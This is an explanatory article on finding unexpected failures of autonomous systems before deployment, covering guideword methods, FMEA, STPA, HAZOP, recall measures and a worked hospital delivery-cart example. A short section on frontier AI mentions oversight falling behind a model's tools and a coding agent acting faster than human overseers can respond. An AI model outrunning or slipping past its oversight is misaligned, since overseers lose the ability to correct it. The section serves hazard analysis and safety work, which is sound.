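# Finding unexpected failures of autonomous systems before deployment: brainstorming, deliberate breaking, harder environments and simulator gaps

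## What counts as an unexpected failure, and the ways of looking for one

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without step-by-step human direction. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents that operate a computer for their users. Every such system has failure modes, which are distinct ways it can go wrong, and its designers try to find the serious ones before deployment. Designers handle much of this routinely. For example, they add a charge gauge because batteries run down and a cleaning schedule because lenses get dirty. An unexpected failure comes from an event or condition that the designers made no provision for.

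Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, asked whether the engineer of a self-driving car or a hospital delivery robot can predict every event and condition it will meet. They work at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel and at IBM, and their answer is no, for five reasons:

- People will invent new objects and machines after the system is in use, and its owners may never install the updates that deal with them.
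- Developers short of time or money leave out some unlikely events on purpose, and count on something else to help, such as a person standing nearby.
- A successful product spreads around the world, including to places its developers never studied.
- Rich surroundings contain so many variables and actors that no testing tool can analyse all their combinations.
- Criminals, hackers and foreign states will attack the system, and they look for exactly those weaknesses that the developers did not prepare for.

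These reasons limit foresight to very different degrees. No workshop held in 2020 could have described a machine invented in 2025. But a developer who drops an unlikely event to save money has already foreseen it, and a resident of the unstudied place could have described its oddities. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent give 2^30 combinations, a little over a billion, but only 435 pairs of conditions, so a search that cannot cover every combination can still cover every pair. It seems safe to conclude that some events will always escape foresight, since any one of the five reasons is enough to support that conclusion, but how many will escape remains an open question.

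An invented example is a delivery cart that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to the nurses' stations on six wards. A laser scanner at shin height measures the distance to whatever is around it, two cameras face forwards, sensors in the wheels record how far it has rolled, and a bumper switch cuts the motor on contact. The cart follows a stored map at walking pace, calls lifts and opens automatic doors by radio, and unlocks its drawers only for a nurse's badge. Its intended environment (the places, conditions and users its designers built it for) is the level, well-lit corridors of one modern hospital, with staff, patients, visitors, beds and trolleys in them.

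### What "unexpected" means

Marron and colleagues define the word by what the system can represent, whatever its engineers may have foreseen. They start from an ontology, which is a catalogue of the kinds of things, events and states in some part of the world. An object, event or state that belongs to one of these kinds is unexpected for a given system if either

(a) the system has no representation of that kind, or

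(b) it has one, but cannot effectively match the object, event or state to it while running.

Suppose the cart's software has categories for people, beds, trolleys, walls and doors. A therapy dog satisfies (a), because the software has no category for dogs. A patient collapsed across the corridor satisfies (b) if the software recognises only upright people.

The crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 has elements of both (a) and (b). Herzberg was crossing the road away from any crosswalk, and the federal accident investigators' report, quoted in Fortune (2019), said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which fits (a). The radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software at first classified her as a vehicle. Streetsblog (2019) reported that the software then kept changing its classification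 between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict her path, which fits (b). The crash counts as an unexpected failure even though a person crossing in the middle of a road is easy to imagine, because the definition does not require a failure to be unimaginable.

What is unexpected for the system can therefore differ from what is unexpected for its engineers. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) separates the viewpoints of the engineers, the vehicle, and a single machine-learning model inside the vehicle. A model may detect a pedestrian in one video frame and miss the same pedestrian in the next, without the engineers knowing that this happens or why. A trained model can also respond correctly to something its engineers never considered, because it generalises from its training examples, so an unexpected event does not always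 lead to a failure.

### Three kinds of unexpected event

For anyone who has to go looking, it matters a good deal who could have known.

Some failures come from events that nobody on the project had imagined. Madala and Do give the example of a pedestrian in a reflective costume, which the engineers had never seen and so had not allowed for. In the hospital, the cause might be another company's cleaning robot, launched four years after the cart, whose laser dazzles the cart's scanner. Asking the same people more questions will not help much, because none of them has the answer.

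Other events were known to somebody who did not pass the knowledge on. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) sorts hidden assumptions (conditions a system depends on that the people concerned have not stated or noticed) by who is unaware of them. Some are missing from the documents although everyone involved could state them if asked. Some are in code or documents that certain people, such as customers, never see. Others go unnoticed by everyone despite diligent joint work. One example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost in 1999 because its builders assumed that interacting software components used the same units of measurement. Presumably the people who wrote each component knew which units it used. In the cart's case, a night porter might know that the cleaners prop open the fire doors at two in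 the morning, but never have met a designer. Events that developers leave out to save money also belong here when the people who later run the system never hear of the decision.

A failure can also be unexpected because familiar events occur in an unfamiliar combination or on an unfamiliar scale. In 1991 a Patriot missile-defence system missed an incoming missile, with fatal results, because small errors from truncated numbers had built up in its timekeeping. Harel and colleagues connect the failure with an assumption that operators would restart the system often. Rounding errors were already familiar, but a run of that length was new. Waymo's robotaxis may be an example of an unfamiliar combination. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between October 1 and November 6, 2026. Waymo updated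 the software on November 6, but within days three more cars drove into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed with cones. The company then filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections with manual traffic control, shortly after California had barred its cars from freeways, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Cones and freeways are both ordinary, and the cars may have had trouble with the combination, though a general weakness in recognising closed lanes would also explain the incidents. By the last three incidents, Waymo knew about the failure but had not fixed it.

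Combinations fit the definition in *Expecting the Unexpected* awkwardly. The software may represent and correctly match every element of a scene, yet still respond wrongly to the scene as a whole. The scene counts as unexpected only if the catalogue lists that combination as a separate kind, and cataloguing combinations brings back the problem of having a billion of them.

Much of the literature instead uses the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", which Donald Rumsfeld popularised as US defence secretary. Unknown unknowns are roughly the events nobody imagined. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which concerns robots in critical infrastructure, adds "unknown knowns" for things that people know exist but fail to recognise as risks. That term covers much of the other two kinds without separating them, which matters because a designer would search for each differently.

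### Techniques for exploring in advance

Most of *Expecting the Unexpected* concerns how a system should react to surprise, but one paragraph lists ways for designers to explore a domain beforehand and so make ordinary preparations:

- Study the system and its surroundings through documents, existing systems and brainstorming with colleagues and experts.
- Imagine the system in a related but harder environment, such as a self-driving car in a medieval alley full of tourists instead of a quiet suburb, and carry the relevant difficulties back to the original setting.
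- Challenge developers and colleagues to create situations in which the system fails.
- Study famous failures of similar systems in similar environments.
- Build models of the system and its environment, run simulations, and examine the runs for emergent behaviour that suggests a weakness.
- Look for whatever seems too artificial or too simple in those simulations and think it through, so that pedestrians who all behave alike lead to the question of what the car would do about a street juggler.
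- Draft in one's head a legal contract about the system's behaviour, with terms broad enough to cover situations that nobody has listed.

Marron and colleagues propose these techniques but do not test them. They drew their suggestions from discussions with scientists and professionals, expanded them after a student workshop, and presented the paper as a five-minute talk in the new-ideas track of SEAMS 2020, a conference on self-adaptive software. The techniques also find different kinds of event. Brainstorming mostly collects what at least one participant already knows, while a simulation can run through combinations that no one would have the patience to discuss. The harder environment is perhaps the cleverest technique, because an event that nobody would imagine in a suburb may be routine in an alley.

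### Recall and relevance

Recall and relevance measure how well a technique works. Recall is the share of actual failures that the technique found beforehand. Relevance is the share of the technique's findings that could occur and would matter.

recall = (failures that occur and that the technique had found) ÷ (all failures that occur)

relevance = (findings that could occur and would matter) ÷ (all findings)

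Suppose the cart has 20 different serious failures in its first three years. A brainstorming session before its release produced 100 suggestions. Fifteen of them were among the 20 failures, and another 15 were possible and serious but never happened, so the session's recall was 75% (15 of 20) and its relevance was 30% (30 of 100). One experienced porter named four possible and serious failures, three of which happened, so the porter's relevance was 100% and recall was 15%. A designer who looked only at relevance would choose the porter over the session and be unprepared for 17 of the 20 failures.

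Relevance can be checked directly, at least roughly, by showing the findings to people who know the domain. Recall is much harder to establish because nobody has the full list of failures. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) make the same point about testing software at Meta. They write that engineers can measure a test's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct, which is similar to relevance) but can only estimate its recall. They suggest doing this by planting faults and counting how many the tests catch, or by counting the faults that slip through into real use.

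One advantage of counting the failures that a search missed is that they really happened. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, for instance, 9 of 22 reported hospital drug incidents were of types that teams of staff had not listed. But the count depends on people reporting incidents, and a rare failure may take years to show up.

Planting faults lets researchers estimate a test's recall, the share of all faults it finds, before release. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) describes software that checks maps for self-driving cars. The researchers could not compute recall on real maps because nobody knew the complete set of errors, so they built a further test with planted defects. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale, planting 95 defects in 20 web applications and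 letting AI agents explore each application with no instructions about what to test. The best agent found 72.6% of the planted defects, but only 31.2% of its reports matched one. When the researchers audited 20 of its unmatched reports, 11 described genuine defects that had been in the applications all along. The 31.2% therefore understates the share of reports that were correct, because the list of planted defects did not cover every defect present.

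A deeper problem with planted faults is that recall on them may be a poor guide to recall on events that nobody imagined. Wang and colleagues derived their faults from 26 patterns distilled from 3,595 past bug fixes, so the faults are realistic, but all are of kinds that somebody had already met.

A method can also raise only relevant points and still miss others. Marron and Harel (2026), in *Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems*, had language models criticise videos of robots and drones, and judged every point the models raised to be relevant. They did not measure recall, and human observers sometimes noticed things the models had missed.

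Harman and colleagues observe that working software engineers care more about precision than recall, because they soon stop using a tool that wastes their time with false alarms. They suggest holding precision at 0.8 or better, which allows at most one false alarm for every four correct ones, and then measuring how much recall a tool achieves. For a machine that can injure people, it seems reasonable to accept many more false alarms, because losing an hour to a silly suggestion about the cart is much less serious than a blocked fire exit.

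### Where to put the effort

Practitioners disagree about which kind of search deserves the effort, and some doubt that searching should come first at all.

Some researchers think the best way to find failures is to reason about the system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain they have found every significant risk. It recommends Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which works through the ways control of a system can lead to a loss. The paper's most striking evidence is a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Such judgements are easier to make in hindsight, as this one was.

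Those who prefer attacking the system want someone to actually make it fail. Hostile outsiders will look for whatever the developers overlooked, so a friendly attacker may as well find it first. A successful attack also produces a concrete failure that colleagues cannot dismiss as far-fetched, though it may be one that ordinary use would never cause.

People who trust exposure to real use make roughly that complaint. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) argues that threat models and staged failures describe what a system might do but do not reveal which breakdowns recur in practice. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) proposes software that sorts the failures in robots' records into types, since there are too many records for experts to read by hand. With this approach, each failure has to happen to somebody before anyone can learn from it.

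Simulation avoids that drawback and can cover far more situations than a test track. Harel and Marron (2021), in *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems*, accept that simulators are becoming more varied and realistic but call them "still constrained and synthetic". A failure may occur only in the simulator or only in the real world.

Some engineers would spend the money on making systems better able to cope with unexpected events. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), on mobile-phone networks, treats unanticipated events as completely unpredictable at design time and concludes that a system must be able to absorb them. How widely this argument applies depends on which of the three kinds of event causes most of the harm. If a porter or a nurse nearly always knew that such an event could happen, the hospital should spend more on talking to staff before it buys the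 cart. If nobody could have known, it would do better to pay for a cart that stops safely and calls for help when its software cannot make sense of what is in the corridor.

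## Asking experts: guidewords, worksheets and brainstorming

A hospital can question its porters and nurses about the delivery cart before it is built. They need only a drawing and a plain description, so they can start in the first week of a project, when moving a sensor or adding a lock still costs very little. Testing requires a working machine or a simulator, and incident reports are available only after an incident. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) gives an example from aviation. Many large airliners have landing-gear wheels that swivel freely, but the Airbus A380 can steer its gear. An engineer could see from the design alone that an A380 might land with its wheels out of line with its direction of travel.

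Experts can also think of events that no test has produced. A test fleet might drive for years without passing a manhole as it explodes, but an engineer from the electricity company knows that manholes do explode. Consulting experts also takes little staff time compared with most testing. Six people meeting for two four-hour afternoons use 48 hours.

Without a set method, though, people tend to mention whatever comes to mind first and stop when the conversation slows. Some AI developers seem to work in roughly this way. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that their safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. Older industries have several systematic methods for doing this.

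### Four methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949, and carmakers, hospitals and food companies now use it too. The team first settles which parts it will cover. For each part it writes down every way the part could fail, what could cause the failure, and what the failure would do to neighbouring parts and then to the whole system. It then scores each failure for severity, for how often it is likely to occur, and for how hard it would be to detect in time. The scores usually run from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and the team multiplies them:

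risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose one of the cart's drawer locks can fail open, and the team scores this failure 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection. The product is 60. A touchscreen that freezes for a few seconds scores 3, 8 and 4, for a product of 96, so the team would repair the screen before the lock. A team that uses this number should therefore also look at severity separately. In 2019, the handbook shared by American and German carmakers replaced the number with priority levels.

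FMEA has a larger gap for anyone looking for unexpected failures. Under its usual ground rules, the team assumes that only one thing fails at a time and everything else works normally. That assumption suits faults such as worn bearings and dirty lenses, but not failures caused by familiar events in unfamiliar combinations.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the system should do. It came out of the British chemical company ICI, where in 1963 three people spent three days a week for four months going through the design of a phenol plant. They first asked what alternatives there were to each part of the design, and later asked how each part might deviate from its purpose. Today a HAZOP team divides the system into sections and states the intention behind each one, such as "this pipe carries acid to the tank". It then takes a property of that section, such as flow, pressure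 or timing, and applies guidewords to it in a fixed order. Guidewords such as "no", "late" or "more" suggest ways to deviate, so for flow the team considers no flow, more flow, less flow and reverse flow. For each deviation that makes sense, the team works out the possible causes and consequences and whether the existing safeguards are enough, then records the answer and any action before moving to the next word. Following a fixed order is tedious, but it makes the team discuss deviations that nobody would otherwise have thought of, such as reverse flow in a particular pipe.

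The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is similar to HAZOP but quicker. The team looks at the whole system or a large piece of it, and the leader brings a short list of headings such as staff errors, equipment, supplies, timing and outside events. Under each heading, people ask questions that begin "What if" or "How could", such as "What if the power fails while the cart is in the lift?" or "How could a visitor send it to the wrong ward?" The team notes causes, consequences and existing safeguards, ranks the risks, agrees on actions, and then goes through the headings again to check for anything it missed. Molloy and McDermid describe an even shorter list for the first look at a whole vehicle. The analysts ask what happens if a function does not operate when it should, operates when it should not (such as emergency braking with nothing in front of the car), or operates wrongly.

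Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson began developing in 2004, treats an accident as a failure to control the system. It has four steps:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surroundings are at their worst. For the cart, a loss might be that a patient swallows somebody else's medicine, and the hazard an unlocked drawer with no nurse beside it.
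2. The team draws the control loops: who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. The cart's software commands the lock, and the badge reader and a sensor in the drawer report to the software. Above the software are the nurse, the pharmacy and the hospital's managers.
3. For each command, the team asks how it could be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a command that is needed, give one that is not, give it at the wrong moment, or keep it up for the wrong length of time.
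4. The team works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about.

Say the nurse's badge unlocks the drawer for 60 seconds. The nurse opens it, hears an alarm five seconds later and runs off, and a confused patient takes something from the drawer. The lock, the badge reader, the timer and the software all did what their designers specified. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that every component in a control loop can operate properly and the outcome can still be a loss. A team that checked the cart part by part could easily miss this scenario, because no part failed.

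### The cart in a guideword table

Here are six rows of a guideword table for the cart. A full table would apply every guideword to every function and add columns for safeguards and actions.

| Function | Guideword | What goes wrong | How it could happen | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect obstacles | No | The cart does not register an object ahead | A shelf on a parked trolley juts out above the laser's beam while low sun dazzles the cameras | The cart pushes the trolley into a patient |
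| Detect obstacles | Intermittent | An object appears and disappears | A patient's walking frame moves in and out of the beam | The cart stops and starts at the patient's heels |
| Open automatic doors | As well as | A second door opens too | Two doors respond to the same radio code | A patient wanders out of a locked ward |
| Open automatic doors | Late | The door opens after the cart has arrived | Other equipment interferes with the radio | The cart blocks the corridor as staff rush a bed to surgery |
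| Ride the lift | Other than | The cart gets out on the wrong floor | A visitor called the lift, and the two floors look alike | The cart follows the wrong map, and a ward waits for its medicines |
| Unlock a drawer | More | The drawer stays unlocked too long | An alarm calls the nurse away | A patient takes someone else's medicine |

Once the function and the guideword are side by side, this takes more knowledge than imagination, and no one person has all the knowledge needed. An engineer knows the height of the laser beam, a nurse knows how often alarms interrupt her, and anyone who has used the lift knows that visitors call it.

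The propped-open fire doors that the night porter knows about would probably not turn up. The function is to open doors, so a door that is already open looks like success. Only someone who thought of the fire regulations, or who had walked the corridor at night, would see it as a deviation.

On the other hand, guidewords can help a team anticipate some events that nobody could picture in detail, such as the later arrival of the cleaning robot whose laser dazzles the cart. A team that applied "as well as" to the light returning to the cart's scanner would get "light from somewhere else arrives too", and an optics engineer would know that another laser could be the source. The team could then require the cart to stop when stray light blinds its scanner, without knowing which machine the light would come from. This is perhaps the best reason to use guidewords rather than simply ask people what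 worries them, because a guideword leads people to a whole class of events, which a design can often handle.

### Guidewords for machines that perceive

The classic guidewords came from pipes and tanks, and a camera image is a good deal more complicated than a flow of acid. Molloy and McDermid, at the University of York, adapted them to the software that builds an autonomous system's picture of its surroundings. They look for what they call a hazardous internal system state, in which that picture differs significantly from the real world. The part of the software that decides what to do has to trust the picture, since it has nothing else to check it against. Correct decision-making can therefore still lead to a crash. Their revised guidewords are:

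- No or not: the system misses a relevant element of the scene.
- More, less: it identifies several elements too many, or several too few.
- As well as, part of: it identifies one thing that is not there, or misses one that is.
- Other than or instead: it puts something in the wrong class, such as a pedestrian taken for a fixed object.
- Reverse: it gets a direction backwards, so that a pedestrian who is walking away seems to approach.
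- Early, late: it identifies something sooner or later than safe behaviour requires.
- Intermittent: an element comes and goes from image to image, or keeps changing class.

Molloy and McDermid dropped the classic guidewords "before" and "after" because they care about what is in the picture, not the order in which it got there. They added "intermittent" because of known malfunctions. They admit that several of the guidewords overlap and the list may shrink with experience.

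One of their worked examples is a car that uses a camera to stay in the centre of its lane. The function is lane centring, the property is the recognition of lane markings, and the guideword is "less", so the system recognises fewer markings than there are. The car may then drift out of its lane, across traffic going the same way on a motorway or into oncoming traffic on a smaller road. Possible causes include a faulty camera, a misread image and weather that hides the markings. The analysts use worksheet rows like this one to derive safety requirements, such as a cross-check between two kinds of sensor.

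The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe fits two of the guidewords. Uber's software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact, which is "late", and before that it kept changing her class, which is "intermittent". Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would travel along the turning lanes rather than across the road. Molloy and McDermid chose their guidewords with known failures in mind, so the fit doesn't prove that a team in 2017 would have foreseen the crash. Still, applying "intermittent" to classification leads naturally to the question Uber needed to ask, which is what happens to an object's track when its class changes.

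They expect some readers to object that competent designers would catch such obvious problems anyway, and they answer that the problems are getting into vehicles on the road, however easy they may be to find in principle. I think most engineers would say the tedium is a stronger objection. The number of rows grows with every function, property, guideword and driving situation, and bored people make mistakes. The published table for emergency braking appears to contain one. It lists braking too early and a frustrated driver as the results when the radar reports too long a distance, and braking too late and a collision when it reports too short a distance. These results should be the other way round, as they are in the same paper's table for cruise control. A manufacturer that relied on the row as printed would treat a potentially fatal error as a nuisance, so someone who did not fill in the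 worksheet should review it.

### A catalogue of road hazards

*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) applies guidewords to the surroundings instead of the machine. Its method, GOBI (a guideword- and ontology-based method for identifying road hazards), has five steps. The analyst catalogues everything that may be on or near a road, applies guidewords to each entry, analyses the resulting hazards, searches the internet for videos and photographs of each hazard, and labels these recordings in detail. The recordings often show something new, which the analyst adds to the catalogue.

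The 98 guidewords are much more specific than "more" and "less". They include "abandoned", "blinding", "collapsing", "leaking", "misleading", "panicked", "pranking" and "vandalized". A catalogue of only 200 entries would make 19,600 pairs with them, so the analyst has to discard most pairs quickly as meaningless or implausible. A few of the words, such as "surprising" and "unusual", give little help because the analyst still has to work out what would be surprising or unusual.

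The paper's worked example combines the words "exploding" and "manhole". Gas from sewers or smouldering cable insulation collects underground and ignites. The blast can overturn a car or throw the cover tens of metres into the air, and it leaves a hole that other cars may drive into. Smoke sometimes comes out of the vents for minutes beforehand. Czarnecki concludes that an automated car should recognise the smoke, keep its distance, and watch for a falling cover and an open hole. New York's fire department sent crews to manhole explosions nearly 4,000 times between 2009 and 2018, or about once a day, though many design teams would probably have laughed at the suggestion that a car should be prepared for one.

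The catalogue now holds 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images. They include costumed pedestrians, ice falling from bridges, people on pogo sticks and pedestrians who tease autonomous cars. Only about 100 of the conditions came from the first systematic pass with the guidewords, which used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to help suggest candidates. The rest, about 70%, came from finding and watching recordings.

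This result does not establish a recall of 30% for guidewords. Czarnecki points out that hazards can be divided into categories in many ways, and eleven of his 347 concern manholes. He also chose when to end the first pass, and added more guidewords afterwards. Still, even a methodical analyst helped by language models seems to have missed many hazards that dashboard cameras had already filmed, so a team that has finished its table should also look at recordings.

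Most of the recordings show human drivers, so they leave out some failures that only machines have. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. A search for hazards in ordinary dashcam footage would be unlikely to find this failure, because human drivers don't make that mistake. Applying the guideword "other than" to traffic-light recognition might find it.

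### Guidewords for frontier AI

Analysts have begun to apply the same methods to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses STPA to derive constraints. One is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A team can then ask how each command in the control loop might break this constraint. For instance, the developer might give a model new tools a week before updating the monitoring.

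Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose using guidewords on the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Whoever has to approve the deployment would apply a fixed set of guidewords to every claim, piece of evidence, assumption and deliberate simplification in the argument, to find what they do not understand. Each gap goes into a register with two judgements: how well the person understands the point, and whether the decision depends on understanding it. A manager who cannot explain how a test works, but needs only its result, can record that and move on. If the decision depends on an assumption she only half understands, she has to close the gap, justify trusting someone else's judgement, or refuse to decide.

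The group worked through the example of an invented robot maker that wants an AI coding agent to write software for its robots. One of the group's objections to the safety case is that the agent might act faster than human overseers can respond. The group found its objections by other means, including a brainstorm, but applying the guideword "late" to the claim about oversight would raise the same one. The group devised the guideword sweep as one of several tests of understanding and has not yet tried those tests out. Guidewords can only be applied to claims already in the argument, so the sweep may miss a danger that the argument leaves out altogether.

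### Which method finds more

Few experiments have compared the methods directly. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart use FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from an accident and works backwards, joining causes with "and" and "or" until only basic events remain. The students formed three groups of seven, and each group used each method once, on a different system each time. The systems were anti-lock brakes, a train door controller, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. For each method, students had two hours of training and then up to two hours to use it.

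The researchers counted the safety requirements for software that each group wrote down. A requirement might be, for example, that the doors must not open while the train is moving. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as a missing input or a wrong output. The averages were:

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
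| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall, is the number of requirements each method found divided by the total from all three methods. It leaves out any requirement that all three missed, so it does not measure the share of real failures that a method found. The three shares add up to 100%, so either no two methods found the same requirement or, more likely, duplicates were counted twice. Nobody compared the requirements with later accidents, as hospital researchers have done with lists of drug errors.

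The paper concludes that STPA is the most thorough method but the least efficient, because it took the longest. The claim about efficiency seems doubtful, because students using STPA produced about 23% of the pool of requirements per hour of work, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees.

The students had the same training and the same documents, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to what beginners get out of each method in an afternoon. That is useful because many engineers who build autonomous systems are beginners at safety analysis. It is weak evidence about a HAZOP leader with twenty years' experience, who may find much the same hazards with any worksheet. No student had driven a train or maintained its doors, so the experiment also left out the practical knowledge that makes it worth inviting a porter. The sample was small too, because the 21 students worked in groups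 and handed in only nine joint lists in all.

An earlier comparison by Leveson and colleagues, summarised by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, found that STPA caught hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the aviation industry's standard process missed, especially ones involving software and people. This supports the same conclusion, but the comparison was not independent, because Leveson invented STPA.

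*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on whether structured prompts help people find bugs in AI software at all. The paper introduces CheckList, a method for testing programs that process language. It gives the tester a list of abilities to check, such as handling negation or the order of events, and several types of test to try for each. It also includes software that turns a template into hundreds of test sentences. Eighteen people with experience in the field had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help wrote about 6 tests each and found about 2 bugs of at least moderate severity. Those given short descriptions of the abilities to check wrote about 10 tests and found between 5 and 6 such bugs, and those also given the templates wrote about 13 tests and found about 6. The descriptions alone therefore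 produced most of the gain.

The participants ran their tests and saw the model fail, so these were real bugs, which makes the result firmer than a count of imagined hazards. But each condition had only six people, and they had a working model to try their ideas on, which the designers of the cart would not have at the start. In the same paper, a Microsoft team spent about five hours with CheckList and found new bugs in a commercial product that it had already tested extensively. Another five hours of testing of any kind might have found some of them.

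*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that makers of machine-learning products rarely adopt FMEA or STPA, because both take a lot of time and depend on highly experienced specialists. It proposes that language models do part of the work. The complaint about time is fair. ICI's first study took roughly 150 working days of staff time, and a HAZOP of a medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, needs around 40 meetings. The 48 hours for the cart would be enough for a SWIFT session and a partial guideword table, but not for a full study by every method.

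### Running the session

The usual advice for a HAZOP is to have at least five people. The leader should know the method well but should not have worked on the design. A second person keeps the record. A designer explains what the system should do, someone who will use it explains what happens in practice, and someone who will maintain it explains what breaks. For the cart, the users should include a night porter as well as a day nurse. The design should stay fixed while the team studies it, and sessions should be short enough for people to stay alert.

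The traditional meeting has a serious defect, because people produce fewer ideas when they have to take turns talking. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, compared groups that brainstormed aloud with the same number of people who worked alone and pooled their ideas afterwards. The people who worked alone produced clearly more ideas, even after duplicates were removed. Diehl and Stroebe tested whether this was because group members leave the effort to others, fear criticism, or have to wait their turn, and found that waiting accounted for most of the loss. The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which people sat in separate rooms and a light showed them when they could speak. Those who had to wait while others spoke produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak at any time, even if they could not hear the others.

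These experiments counted ideas on open-ended questions, and the results may not apply to finding hazards. The porter's remark about the fire doors reveals a hazard only when an engineer hears it and realises what the cart will do next, so a team that never talked would also miss some hazards. A sensible compromise is for the leader to read out a function and a guideword and have everybody write silently for two minutes. The recorder then collects the answers before the group discusses them.

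Changing people's point of view may also help. In *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method for Autonomous Systems*, Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2025) have system architects vary the type and direction of the relations between a system and its surroundings. The types are control, influence and appreciation (roughly, what one can only take into account). In the hospital, the designers normally think of the cart as calling the lift. If they reverse the relation, they may wonder what happens when the lift's fire program takes over and sends the cart to the ground floor.

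The premortem is a popular exercise of the same sort. The leader tells the team that the project has already failed, and each person writes down why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised it, wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that research had found a 30% improvement in people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes. He was citing *Back to the Future* (1989), in which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or only possible. They measured the length and type of the explanations but did not score them for correctness.

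Certainty had a large effect on people's explanations, while moving the event between past and future made little difference. When people took the event as definite, their explanations were longer and contained a higher proportion of specific incidents, as opposed to general conditions. A design team can turn specific incidents into tests, though nobody has shown that they are more often right. The result suggests that the leader should say that the cart has injured a patient and ask what happened, rather than ask how the cart might injure someone next year.

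## Finding hidden assumptions by examining documents and other systems

The guideword table for the hospital cart would probably miss the fire doors that the cleaners prop open at night. The designers assume that a door stays shut until the cart signals it to open, and nobody writes this down. Harel and colleagues connect many famous failures with hidden assumptions like this. Programmers who stored years as two digits assumed that every year would begin with "19", which led to the year-2000 bug. The mismatched units that caused the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter are another example.

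In both cases, many people had the missing knowledge. Every programmer in 1985, for example, knew that the year 2000 was coming. The best reason to look for hidden assumptions is that a team often already knows enough to remove one as soon as somebody asks the right question.

An outsider is more likely to question a design's hidden assumptions. People who have worked on the design for years share its vocabulary and have stopped noticing what it depends on. A newcomer needs everything explained, and some of the explanations will sound odd. Companies already bring in outside experts to review complex systems. Harel and colleagues want to make these reviews more methodical and automate part of the work, so that a team can repeat them throughout development.

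The list of famous failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because with hindsight almost any failure can be blamed on a false assumption. For the Patriot failure, Harel and colleagues offer a second candidate besides frequent restarts, the assumption that incoming missiles would stay below a certain speed. The list also doesn't show how many of these assumptions a reviewer would have picked out in advance from the thousands of harmless ones in the same designs.

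Many assumptions are harmless or even useful. A business program that prints an error message and stops relies on someone being there to read it, which takes less work than making the program handle every error. A team that finds such an assumption can document it, warn the users, or change the system so that the assumption no longer matters.

### How an assumption stays hidden

The remedy for a hidden assumption depends largely on who is unaware of it. If everyone on the project already knows it, somebody can simply write it down. If it is in the code but customers don't know about it, somebody can tell them. If nobody has noticed it, Harel and colleagues suggest looking in the more esoteric parts of the domain and of the development process. Who is unaware can also change over time, since a condition that was too obvious to record in the first month may be unknown five years later, when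 the people who knew it have changed jobs.

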